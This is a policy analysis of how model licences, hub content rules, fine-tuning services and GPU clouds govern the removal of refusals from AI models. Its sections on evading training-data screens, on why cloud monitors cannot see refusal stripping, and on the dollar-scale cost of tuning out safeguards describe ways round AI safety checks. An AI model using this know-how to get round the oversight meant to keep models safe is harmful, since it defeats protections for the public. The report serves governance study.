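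NVIDIA's older clause is falling out of use, but it covers the effect of a change, while Meta, Google and Anthropic wrote theirs around attempts or intentions. A developer who reduces the efficacy of a guardrail by accident could therefore breach it. The clause also doesn't specify a method, so it would cover a developer who edits the weights directly without any training. It is unclear whether "safety guardrail" includes refusals. NVIDIA mentions guardrail hyperparameters, meaning adjustable settings, which suggests a filter. But it also defines the model to include its learned weights, and the refusals are in the weights, so the reading that includes refusals seems better.

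### Licences with no safety rules

Many open models carry no restrictions on use or modification. The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences, written for ordinary software, let anyone use, change and redistribute a work for any purpose, mainly on condition that they keep the copyright and licence notices. Mike Dolan, a senior vice president at the Linux Foundation, says in *NVIDIA Lends Support to OpenMDW Licensing Framework for AI Models* (2026) that most providers of open-source models use one or the other. Dolan was promoting an alternative, but he was complaining that the two licences fit AI models badly, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate how many companies use them.

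In a post accompanying the 2024 survey, Klyman gives several reasons why a maker might set no restrictions. A model released for research may attract less safety testing if its licence forbids harmful outputs. Some makers expect the companies that build on their model to add their own rules, and others rush the release and leave the paperwork incomplete.

These licences now cover capable models. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3 Flash* catalogue page lists the model, which is related to the one whose refusals Anthropic's researchers removed, under an MIT licence. NVIDIA also applies its own *Open Model Agreement* to downloads from the catalogue, which has no guardrail clause either. Someone who strips GLM-5.3-Flash of its refusals therefore breaks no promise to Z.ai or NVIDIA, though the law still applies to what they do with the model afterwards.

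### Rules on publication

A developer who publishes a tuned model must also follow the rules of the hub that hosts it. Hugging Face regulates uploads as "content", which includes models. Its policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, restricts content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". This wording describes a model built to write viruses, but it poorly describes a general-purpose model that generates malicious code only when somebody asks for it.

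The same difficulty arises with sexual images. ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* says that Hugging Face prohibits sexual content made without the consent of the person shown. That rule can clearly cover an image, but it is less clear whether it covers a model that could produce one. The question became practical in 2025, when users re-uploaded thousands of models of real people to Hugging Face after another site, Civitai, had banned them, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

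One clause does concern what a model could do. The *Hugging Face Content Policy*, as preserved by ConductAtlas, says that before uploading anything, particularly machine-learning files, users must "take appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that someone could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. This is the closest any of these texts comes to a safety duty attached to the finished model, and it applies whatever the publisher says the model is for. But it covers only two kinds of harm and leaves "appropriate steps" undefined, and ConductAtlas labels it as a duty of Australian users.

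Hugging Face has also reserved the power to take down almost any model. Its *Terms of Service* (2022) allow it to remove content "at our sole discretion" if it has a concern, and its content policy lets it moderate further kinds of material as machine learning develops. These clauses work badly as rules, though, because developers cannot tell from them which models not to upload.

### How restrictions pass from one user to the next

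A fine-tuned model often reaches people who never dealt with its original maker. To extend their rules to these people, makers rely on flow-down clauses, which require customers to impose the same restrictions on their own users.

The weakest kind requires only that a copy of the licence accompany the model. Meta requires this of anyone who redistributes Llama models, and NVIDIA's *Community Model License* requires it for original and derived models. Google went further with Gemma 3, requiring developers who passed on the model or a derivative to include its restrictions as an enforceable provision in their agreement with the recipient. Black Forest Labs makes its customers on Microsoft's cloud responsible for other people's conduct by forbidding them to "allow or facilitate" a breach by any third party, including their own end users.

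Companies that serve their own models can apply one policy to everyone who uses them. Anthropic's usage policy covers anyone who submits inputs to its products, including people who reach Claude through another company's app or through Amazon's or Google's cloud. Customers on those clouds must also follow the cloud's policies. So if Developer A tuned a Claude model through Amazon, A would have to follow both companies' policies, and the clinic's patients would be subject to Anthropic's, possibly without knowing it existed.

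Some clauses can fail to reach downstream users. In the October 2025 version of its *Open Model License*, NVIDIA requires developers to pass on a copy of the agreement when they distribute "the Model", which is NVIDIA's original. For their own derived models, they may offer "additional or different license terms". NVIDIA says elsewhere in the licence that derived models remain subject to its conditions, but a person who downloads Developer B's tuned version could easily see only B's terms and never learn of the guardrail clause.

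LoRA add-ons complicate matters because B can publish one without the model. NVIDIA's *Community Model License* counts "extensions or enhancements" as derived models, which should include LoRA add-ons. But the 2026 agreement excludes works that "remain separable from" the original, and an add-on in its own file is arguably separable. This matters little under the 2026 agreement, which has no safety rules to pass on, but a maker that used the same wording in a stricter licence could lose all control over add-ons.

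In practice, developers often drop a model's restrictions when they build on it, which Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) call "license drift" in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*. They traced licences across 1.6 million models on Hugging Face and 140,000 software projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, the application's developers had dropped restrictive clauses by issuing the work under a permissive licence. The figure covers all restrictions, including bans on commercial use, so the rate for safety rules alone could be higher or lower. Dropping a clause doesn't release the developer who accepted it, but people further down the chain no longer see the rule, and the original maker is least likely to know about them.

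### The three developers under the texts

The most important decision for Developers B and C is which model to use. The table separates models under Apache or MIT licences from those under the Llama licence or NVIDIA's older *Open Model License*.

| Developer | Rules on use | Rules on modification | Rules on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, on a fine-tuning service | A long list, with limits on medical advice | Bans on deliberately getting around safeguards; accidental loss not clearly covered | Few, because the supplier usually keeps the weights |
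| B, with an Apache or MIT model | The cloud's short general list | None | The hub's content policy; licence notices must stay |
| B, with a Llama or older NVIDIA model | The cloud's list and the maker's | Llama: no intentional removal of safety measures. NVIDIA: licence ends if a weakened guardrail is not replaced | The hub's content policy and the maker's terms for redistribution |
| C, with an Apache or MIT model | None | None | None that apply, since C shares nothing |
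| C, with a Llama or older NVIDIA model | The maker's list | The same as for B | None that apply, since C shares nothing |

Developer C can modify two models in the same way on the same home computer and breach only one of their licences. A developer who intends to remove refusals can read the licences first and pick a model whose licence allows it. A rule on modification is therefore close to voluntary for that developer, at least while a permissively licensed model of similar quality is available.

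### A harmless tune that weakens refusals

Suppose Developer A trains a model on ordinary clinic conversations and it becomes more willing to answer harmful requests. A has probably not breached OpenAI's or Anthropic's terms, because A never set out to bypass a safeguard. A's case is weaker if A tests the model, finds that its safeguards have weakened and puts it into service anyway, since doing so knowingly starts to resemble intent. No term requires A to run the test, and skipping it arguably leaves A in a safer contractual position, which is an unfortunate incentive for a rule meant to promote safety.

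Under NVIDIA's older licences, by contrast, A's permission to use the model would end automatically if refusals count as guardrails, without anyone at either company knowing. The *Community Model License* would then require A to stop using the model and destroy every copy. The October 2025 version of the *Open Model License* is more lenient, because A could keep its rights by putting a comparable filter around the chatbot. Adding a filter is sensible anyway, and few terms direct an honest developer towards a repair in this way.

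### A security firm with permission to attack

A bank hires a security firm to break into its network and report the weaknesses. The firm wants a model that will write attack code without refusing. Anthropic exempts security work from its rules on hacking if the system's owner has authorised the work. The bank's consent therefore allows the firm to use Claude for the test, but not to modify it to bypass its guardrails, which only Anthropic can authorise. The firm can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for access with adjusted safeguards.

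OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing" and grants exceptions to particular partners case by case. Google may make exceptions for scientific purposes, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. In early 2024, Klyman cited research that found no comprehensive exemption for researchers at any of seven major developers, so these arrangements are an improvement. But the supplier still decides, and a small firm about to start a contract may not want to wait for an answer.

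If the firm uses open weights, its position again depends on the licence. NVIDIA's *Community Model License* forbids removing guardrails even for a good purpose. Under the *Open Model License*, the firm could argue that keeping the model on an isolated machine, available only to its own testers, is a safeguard "appropriate for your use case". It would have more trouble showing that isolating the model is "substantially similar" to having it refuse requests. An MIT-licensed model comes with no such restrictions. The terms therefore give a law-abiding firm a reason to choose the same unrestricted models that a criminal would choose.

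### An uncensored model with no stated purpose

Developer B removes the refusals from an MIT-licensed model and uploads it to Hugging Face with a name, a file size and no description. Neither the model's licence nor AWS's list forbids this. Hugging Face's policy could be read either way, because the model will generate malicious code on request, but it also has harmless uses such as writing poetry, and B has not encouraged anyone to misuse it.

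GitHub's policy on synthetic media takes a more developed approach to such tools. GitHub examines a project in context, including its configuration, marketing, documentation and the sites it links to. It can therefore identify a tool advertised for making sexual images of real people, but it has much less evidence when the publisher says nothing, which favours B. A publisher who warned that the model would answer dangerous questions might look worse than one who left the page blank.

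Hugging Face could remove B's model under its discretionary clauses, or it could settle for a label. In *Add the "Not-For-All-Audiences" Tag*, a Hugging Face staff member, no-mad, asked the publisher UnfilteredAI to mark a model as sensitive. The strongest argument that B has broken an actual rule is based on the duty to minimise the risk of child-abuse and terrorist material, though that duty may not bind B. Removing the refusals plainly raises that risk, and B took no steps to lower it.

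### What no term clearly forbids

No term in these texts clearly forbids removing the refusals from a model under an Apache or MIT licence, whether on a rented processor or at home. The texts also don't clearly forbid publishing the result as a general-purpose model. On a fine-tuning service, a developer may weaken a model's refusals by accident and release it without testing.

Training on flawed examples is another gap, and perhaps the hardest to close by contract. A developer who unknowingly uploads insecure code or bad medical advice isn't circumventing a safeguard, and if the tuned model still refuses harmful requests, even NVIDIA's old clause would not apply. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules require a qualified person to be involved when a model gives patients medical advice, but nobody has to check the sample conversations used to tune the model.

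## Checks inside fine-tuning services

Fine-tuning services can see more of a developer's work than any other kind of supplier can. They can check the customer's identity, screen the training file, test the finished model, refuse to deploy it, and monitor how it is used. Some of these checks go further than the companies' own terms. For example, a service that tests every finished model can block one that fine-tuning has accidentally made less likely to refuse harmful requests.

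### Identity and payment

Identity checks matter mostly because a supplier that knows who a customer is can later close the account and have some chance of keeping that customer from returning.

Tinker is a fine-tuning service from Thinking Machines, a company founded in 2025 by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. It became generally available that December, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025). Under Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use*, customers must supply accurate account and payment details, must not hide their identity, and must confirm that they are not under trade sanctions. The company does not commit to verifying this information.

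AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* sets out Anthropic's terms for Claude on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running and customising models from several makers. The terms require customers to cooperate with Anthropic's reasonable requests to verify who they are and how they use the service. Microsoft runs an automated fraud check on its Azure cloud. In April, Rajeswari (2026), a support moderator for Microsoft, told a customer that this check was blocking a request to deploy two OpenAI models. The check can act on a customer's whole subscription before Azure creates the model.

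Identity and payment checks don't reveal what a customer plans to train, so someone with a genuine name and a valid bank card can still upload harmful examples.

### Screening the training file

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* is the clearest published account of how a fine-tuning service screens training data. Before training starts, Azure checks the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds material above the severity thresholds, which customers cannot change, the job fails and the customer receives a message naming the categories. Microsoft does not charge for the failed job.

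Harmful content outside those four categories would pass, including insecure code, bad medical advice and possibly instructions for breaking into a network. The page was written when GPT-4o was among the most advanced models that Azure could fine-tune, so Microsoft may check for more now.

OpenAI also screens files, but some customers learn little about its criteria even when a file fails. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer described two jobs that failed because of an "unsafe training file", insisted that the content was clean, and pointed to many similar complaints. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, another customer ran a file through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged almost nothing, but OpenAI still rejected the fine-tuning job. These customers may have been wrong about their files, which nobody else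 on the forum could inspect, but they had no practical way to find out why the files had failed.

Google and Amazon do not appear to publish a comparable account of safety screening, although either may do some. Google Cloud's *Tuning API* specifies the format of the training file and recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. In AWS's *Encryption of custom models*, Amazon promises to use customers' training data only for fine-tuning, which protects privacy, but does not say whether it checks the data for harmful content first.

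*Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that customers can evade screening of individual training examples. Other researchers have found the same.

### Why most flags fall on honest customers

Even a good screen produces mostly false alarms if few customers mean harm. In an invented example, a service receives 10,000 jobs, 50 of which are malicious. Its screen catches 90% of the malicious jobs and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags 45 malicious jobs and 199 honest ones, so only about 18% of its 244 flags are correct.

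The general formula uses the share of jobs that are malicious, $b$, the share of those that the screen catches, $s$, and the share of honest jobs that it wrongly flags, $f$:

$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{sb}{sb + f(1-b)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.005}{0.9 \times 0.005 + 0.02 \times 0.995} \approx 0.18$$

The answer depends heavily on $b$. If there were 500 malicious jobs instead of 50, about 70% of the same screen's flags would be correct, and if there were only five, about 2% would be. A supplier cannot easily measure $b$, because it includes the malicious jobs that the screen missed.

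The supplier could have a person read every flagged file. If each file takes half an hour at $60 an hour, which are again invented figures, the review costs $7,320 in total, or about $163 for each malicious job it confirms. A large company can afford that. But each file costs $30 to review, and some fine-tuning jobs cost less than a dollar. The supplier would lose money on a small job if a person reviewed its file, so it has a financial reason to let the software's decision stand.

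Human review also means that a stranger reads the customer's data, which in Developer A's case is patients' conversations. Microsoft runs its evaluations in private workspaces and does not store training data for them. Customers who chose Azure for this privacy might object more to a human reviewer than to an occasional false alarm.

If nobody reviews the flags, the service rejects 199 legitimate jobs along with the 45 malicious ones. A big customer can probably call someone at the supplier, while a small one may have only the forum. The risk also grows with use, and at a false-alarm rate of 2%, a developer who submits 20 unrelated files has about a one in three chance of at least one wrongful rejection.

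The errors will probably affect some developers more than others. OpenAI has published test scores for its public moderation tool that reflect both missed cases and false alarms, with 1 being perfect. The tool scored 0.950 for sexual content but only 0.673 for instructions on self-harm. The fine-tuning screen may perform differently, but a clinic whose patients mention overdoses and suicidal thoughts will probably face more errors than a shop that trains a model on questions about deliveries.

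A fuller explanation of each rejection would help honest customers fix their files, but it would also show malicious customers what to change. Naming only the categories, as Microsoft does, is a reasonable compromise. A clinic can learn what kind of content to look for without being shown the sentences at fault.

Checking the job as a whole may work better than checking its examples one at a time. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) tested an automated auditor that does this, and it caught about 56% of adversarial jobs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Applied to the invented 10,000 jobs, those rates would give about 28 correct flags and 100 false ones, so a supplier that rejected every flagged job would turn away three or four honest customers for each malicious one. The researchers tested the auditor on difficult cases, and it might catch more of the clumsier attempts.

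### Testing the finished model

Screening the training data cannot reliably detect when fine-tuning will accidentally make a model stop refusing harmful requests, because the data may contain nothing harmful. Testing the finished model avoids this problem because it checks the model's answers directly, so the supplier does not need to know which training examples caused them.

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists the 13 categories in which OpenAI tests every finished model, including threats, hate, self-harm, sexual content involving minors, and instructions for illegal acts. Each category has a pass threshold. If a model misses any of them, OpenAI blocks its deployment and tells the customer which categories it failed. The customer can then add better examples and train again. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the tuned model and scores it in the same four categories it uses for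 training data. It also blocks a model that fails, and does not charge for training it.

If a developer like A accidentally weakens a model's refusals, these tests keep the model out of service until it passes, but the developer learns roughly what went wrong and keeps the account. The contracts lack this remedy, which is much better for an honest mistake than a penalty for breach of contract.

Testing finished models can also make the data screen more accurate. In the invented example, suppose the supplier trains the 244 flagged jobs anyway and rejects any model that fails a test. If 80% of the malicious models and 2% of the honest ones fail, the supplier would reject 36 malicious models and about four honest ones, so 90% of the rejections would be right. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, since a clinic's references to overdoses could set off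 both. The supplier would also release nine malicious models that its screen had flagged, unless someone reviewed them.

One weakness of the tests is that OpenAI compares each model with a fixed threshold rather than with the model before fine-tuning. If the threshold allowed 10% of answers to fail, a model that went from 1% to 8% would pass, and its developer might never learn of the change. A fixed threshold does help when customers fine-tune a model they have already tuned, which OpenAI allows, because the model will fail the test if small losses over several rounds add up to a large one.

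The measurements are also less steady than a simple pass or fail suggests. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) covers 150 tuned versions of two models trained on two data sets. The researchers found surprisingly large differences in safety scores after trivial changes, such as a new random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Testing with a limited number of requests adds more error. If a model gives bad answers to a fraction $p$ of all harmful requests of some kind, and the supplier tries $n$ of them, the measured rate will typically differ from $p$ by about

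$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the true rate is 10%, the rate measured from 100 test requests has a standard error of three percentage points. Measured rates of 7% and 13% would both be unsurprising, so a model close to the threshold could pass or fail by chance.

The supplier can make mistakes too. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a model trained to plan data analysis had failed OpenAI's test. The customer retrained on an earlier data set that had passed, with the same seed and settings, and that model failed as well. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again, which suggests that the fault lay in OpenAI's checks.

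When fine-tuning on one narrow fault makes a model misbehave broadly, the misbehaviour is harder to catch because it can appear in answers to innocent questions. The categories OpenAI checks for include advice that violates its policies, which may cover some bad medical advice, but no category clearly covers insecure code. OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations as well.

Any test covers only a tiny part of what people might ask a model. A pass is therefore stronger evidence that the model is safe when the customer might have made a mistake than when the customer set out to deceive the supplier.

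### Monitoring the model in use

When the supplier keeps the tuned weights, every later request to the model passes through its machines. Amazon stores the custom models that customers make on Bedrock, and Google keeps each tuned version of Gemini in one of its cloud regions. Both companies can therefore watch for abuse without asking anyone for access.

According to OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation*, automated systems look for content that may break the company's rules, outsiders can report violations, and staff may examine what the software flags. OpenAI can then restrict the account.

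OpenAI's *Safety checks* sets out a more specific procedure for GPT-5. Software rates each request by risk. OpenAI emails a warning to an organisation that repeatedly reaches the high-risk level, and cuts off its access to GPT-5 if the requests continue, usually for more than seven days. The restrictions on individual users currently concern suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. But OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning lists only versions of GPT-4.1, an older model, so this procedure is weak evidence of how closely the company watches tuned models.

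Developers can also attach a code to each person's requests, which lets OpenAI block one user instead of the whole organisation. OpenAI recommends these codes but does not require them. If a chatbot like Developer A's used them, OpenAI could block a patient who kept asking about nerve agents without cutting off the entire clinic.

Amazon relies more on software. It may use automated systems to look for breaches of its own terms or the model makers', and may store or review inputs and outputs in limited circumstances, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Amazon rules out human review for some customised versions of Nova, its own family of models, in AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*. This helps protect patients' privacy, but it also means that nobody at Amazon can check whether a flagged exchange was a nurse asking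 about a safe dose.

Monitoring shows how people use a product, which no test before release can do, but it is a poor way to find accidental damage. If no patient makes a harmful request, the clinic's weakened chatbot will look normal, and the supplier may notice the weakness only after somebody has exploited it.

### Tinker and the right to take the weights away

Tinker, the fine-tuning service run by Thinking Machines, gives customers more control than OpenAI's or Microsoft's services do. Customers can choose their own loss function, the formula that measures the model's errors during training, and write the program that runs the training. That program sends data to Tinker as it runs, so Thinking Machines may not have a complete file to screen before training starts. The company reserves "the right (but not the obligation)" to monitor how customers use the service and what they upload.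 It does not promise in its terms to test the finished model for safety.

Customers can also take the tuned weights with them. Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* explains how to download the weights, run them elsewhere or publish them on Hugging Face. The terms allow this for open models that the company designates for download, but not for the company's own models without its written agreement.

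Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* presents hosted fine-tuning as a stage between letting people query a model and releasing its weights. It argues that a provider at this stage can monitor usage, maintain guardrails and revoke access. This is a good argument while the weights stay on the provider's machines, but it does not work once the customer has downloaded them. The terms normally give departing customers 30 days to retrieve their weights. A customer expelled for a breach loses that period, but this has no effect if they have already downloaded the model.

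Thinking Machines does not count an open model's refusals as a lasting safeguard, because developers can fine-tune them away. Before releasing its own open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, it trained versions that complied with harmful requests and tested how dangerous they were. It concluded that these versions gave no help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons beyond what existing open models already gave. A company should run this kind of test before it releases the weights, while it can still decide to keep them private.

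The general acceptable-use policy for Tinker has no clause on removing refusals. It does forbid breaching other companies' terms, so whether a customer may remove refusals depends on the licence of the model being tuned. Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, dated July 2026, covers the company's own weights and forbids removing built-in measures in order to produce prohibited content. A developer who removed those measures for research could argue that the clause did not apply.

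Tinker would also be awkward for Developer A because its terms forbid customers to upload data that includes health information. The clinic could not use real patients' conversations, but sample conversations that its staff invented would probably be acceptable.

The table compares the services by what the companies publish about them. Unpublished checks may exist.

| Service | Training file | Finished model | Later use | Can customers take the weights? |
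|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Screens it, with little explanation of failures | Tests 13 categories and blocks failures | Software and human review | No |
| Microsoft Azure | Screens for four kinds of content | Tests the same four and blocks failures | Content filters | No |
| Google Vertex AI (Gemini) | No published account of a safety screen | No published account of a safety test | Abuse monitoring | No |
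| Amazon Bedrock | No published account of a safety screen | No published account of a safety test | Automated detection, with limited storage or review | No |
| Tinker | May review data, with no duty to do so | No promised test | May monitor, but not after a download | Yes, for designated open models |

### OpenAI's closure of self-serve fine-tuning

OpenAI, the supplier with the most detailed published test, is leaving the fine-tuning business. On 7 May 2026 it closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it. On 2 July it narrowed access to those that had used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. No customer can start a new job after 6 January 2027. OpenAI will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January, along with customers' tuned versions, so a version tuned on the last permitted day would run for about a week on the standard service.

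*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI gave developers its reasons. The company wrote that it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning" because newer models follow instructions and formats much better, and writing a good prompt is now cheaper and faster than fine-tuning. The quoted reasons do not include safety, and there is no good evidence that safety was the motive. A customer who posted part of the email in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money, which is also possible and compatible with falling demand. Laurie Voss of Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, gave an account similar to OpenAI's. Sawers reports Voss's view that a small elite of companies is training models more than ever while most engineers work on prompts, tools and tests.

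Other fine-tuning services remain. Google still offers tuning for Gemini, including Gemini 3 and later versions, and Google Cloud recommends tuning for tasks such as classification, summarising and chat. Sawers lists Claude on Amazon Bedrock among the services still open to business customers in May, and Amazon offers customised versions of Nova. Tinker lets developers tune open models without managing the processors.

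Azure is the closest substitute for a developer who has been using OpenAI. According to davevoutila, Microsoft will let customers tune GPT-4.1 until it retires the original model, and the tuned versions can run for another year. Microsoft (2026) was still adding training options in April. If Developer A moved there, Microsoft would screen the clinic's data and test the finished chatbot, although in fewer categories than OpenAI. On Bedrock or Vertex AI, A would be wise to run a refusal test before and after training, since neither Amazon nor Google publicly promises to run one. If A switched to open weights and trained the model on a rented processor, probably nobody else would run one.

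## What clouds that rent out processors know, and how easily developers can leave

A company that rents out processors cannot test whether a customer's model has stopped refusing harmful requests without opening files it normally promises to leave alone. It can tell who is paying, what hardware they use and for how long, and how hard the machines are working. This information is enough for billing but reveals very little about what a customer is training a model to do. The company can easily close an account, but the customer can often rent the same kind of processor elsewhere within minutes.

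### What a cloud can observe

For *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) studied the privacy policies of large and small clouds and interviewed six providers. The table summarises their findings, with the last column adapted to fine-tuning.

| Information | Does the cloud have it? | What it reveals about a fine-tuning job |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment card, internet address | Yes, but customers can fake much of it | Who is probably responsible |
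| Type and number of processors, hours of use | Yes, and customers can hardly disguise it | The largest job the customer could have run |
| Power use and network traffic between machines | Usually | Whether the work looks like training |
| How busy each processor and its memory are | Some clouds collect it | The same, in more detail |
| Code, training data and weights | Normally not | What the customer is training the model to do |

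Cloud providers generally look at customers' data only with permission, to keep the machines working, or when the law compels them. Some also rent out whole physical servers on which the customer controls all the software, so the provider can measure even less.

Heim and colleagues describe software that used power and traffic readings to tell ten AI model designs apart with 95% accuracy. They doubt it would do as well in a commercial data centre, because the researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. Even perfectly accurate software would reveal little about how fine-tuning affected a model's safety training, because the processor's workload depends on the model's size and the amount of text, and hardly at all on what the text means. A set of clinic conversations and a set of harmful requests of the same length would produce nearly identical readings.

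Confidential computing might offer a way around this. It uses special hardware that lets a customer prove something about a job without showing the cloud the data. An honest developer might use it to prove that a tuned model had passed a refusal test. In 2024 Heim and colleagues considered the technique promising but unproven in commercial use. It also depends on the customer's cooperation, and the same hardware can make a job harder for the cloud to inspect.

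### The proposal to regulate through clouds

Heim and colleagues want governments to use cloud providers as intermediaries, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. Providers would secure the models on their machines, keep records of who used how much computing, verify some of what customers report, and cut off customers who broke the rules. The proposal is well suited to regulating companies that train the largest models, because they need tens of thousands of processors for months and few providers can supply that many.

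Heim and colleagues limit their proposal to the most advanced models, partly to protect privacy and partly to spare small firms the burden. Even if governments adopted it in full, it would not cover a developer who rents one processor for an afternoon.

Little of the proposal has become law in the United States. The proposal built on President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required companies to report training runs of more than $10^{26}$ operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the government had finished a related rule on identifying clouds' foreign customers.

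Clouds can still enforce their own terms without a new law. They routinely close accounts, which Heim and colleagues rate as highly feasible. But Heim and colleagues found that a cloud could not yet block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. Clouds therefore have a strong penalty but often can't tell when to use it.

### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense because of how the unit was using them, as Smith (2025) told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. On 6 August, the Guardian had reported that the unit, an intelligence agency called Unit 8200, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers.

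Microsoft had already investigated the ministry. In May, after interviewing dozens of employees and hiring an outside firm, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence of a breach. It began a second review after the Guardian's article, again without opening the customer's files. The investigators found support for parts of the article in Microsoft's own business records, including evidence that the unit used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources "had information we could not access" because of Microsoft's privacy commitments.

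Some of those business records presumably existed in May too. The Guardian's allegations were specific enough that the second group of investigators knew where to look. A cloud that promises not to read its customers' files can still enforce its terms, but it may need an outsider to tell it what they are doing.

The penalty probably did little to stop the surveillance. The unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, weeks before Microsoft acted, according to *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a Guardian report reprinted in the Irish Examiner. The store held as much as 8,000 terabytes, and intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not respond to the Guardian's request for comment. Israeli military officials told local news outlets that the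 unit had backed up its data and lost no operational capability, according to *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025). The officials had a reason to play down the damage, but their account fits the Guardian's.

Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* describes five improvements, such as closer review of national security contracts before signing and an anonymous channel for employees to report concerns. None involves inspecting customers' files. The company is trying to get more and earlier tips. This is sensible for large and controversial contracts but unlikely to help with small developers, because few reporters or Microsoft employees will hear of them.

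### A training job for a dollar or two

Suppose Developer B fine-tunes a model with eight billion weights on 10 million tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. That might be 20,000 examples of 500 tokens each. Training takes about six operations per weight for every token, two to produce the output and four to work out how to adjust the weights. With $N$ weights and $D$ tokens, the total is

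$$C \approx 6ND = 6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{7} = 4.8 \times 10^{17}$$

An H100, a widely rented NVIDIA processor, can perform at most about $10^{15}$ operations per second in a number format commonly used for training. At 40% of that speed, the job takes 20 minutes. Heim and colleagues' assumptions for very large training runs imply a slower rate of about $2.1 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, at which B would need about 37 minutes.

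EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of actual rentals put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At those prices, B's job would cost between about $0.90 and $2.20. H100 prices were rising in late November, and newer processors cost much more per hour. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 for the B200, but the B200 also works faster.

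The job could run on an A100, the H100's predecessor. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) lists one provider's price for an A100 at $1.35 an hour. The A100 is about a third as fast as the H100, so the job would take a little over an hour and cost about $1.45.

These estimates leave out setting up the machine, failed attempts and testing, which could multiply the bill several times, though it would still be small. They also assume that B trains all eight billion weights, which normally takes more memory than a single H100 has. On one processor, B would probably train a LoRA add-on instead, which needs about a third fewer operations.

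B's job is about 200 million times smaller than the reporting threshold in Biden's order. The cloud sees one customer using one common processor for less than an hour, as a student might for a class or a designer for a short animation. Because $6ND$ doesn't depend on the content of the training examples, the cloud could measure the number of operations exactly and still not know whether B was removing refusals or teaching the model to write recipes.

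Disguising the work is also cheap at this scale. Heim and colleagues point out that hiding a training run usually makes it less efficient, which might deter a customer spending tens of millions of dollars. If B wasted half the computing, the job would cost another dollar or two.

Removing refusals from a very large model takes more computing, but clouds would still struggle to notice it. Anthropic's researchers used about 2,200 processor-hours to modify GLM-5.3. Heim and colleagues illustrate the threshold with a training run on 60,000 H100s for 90 days, which would take about 130 million processor-hours.

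### Another cloud, a home computer or an uncensored service

If a cloud did find out and closed B's account, B could rent from another. The October price survey covered 34 providers of H100s. Massed Compute's *Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand*, a sales page, advertises hourly rentals with no contract, a one-hour minimum and a setup time of about 90 seconds. Even if setup took an hour, the ban would hardly inconvenience B, who would need to move only the training examples and software and could download the original model again.

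Clouds could make bans more effective by telling each other whom they have banned. Heim and colleagues note that clouds already exchange information with other companies to prevent fraud, and suggest that they might also share information about customers who split large training runs among several providers. Sharing a list of people banned for removing refusals from models would be a much bigger step, since most clouds have no rule against removing refusals.

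A developer can also work at home. If a home processor were a tenth as fast as the H100 in the 20-minute estimate, B's job would take a little over three hours. The research firm 10a Labs reports in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) that 41% of the repositories it counted held models with three to eight billion weights, the sizes easiest to run on consumer processors and laptops. Many developers don't need to train anything, because finished uncensored models are already on the hubs.

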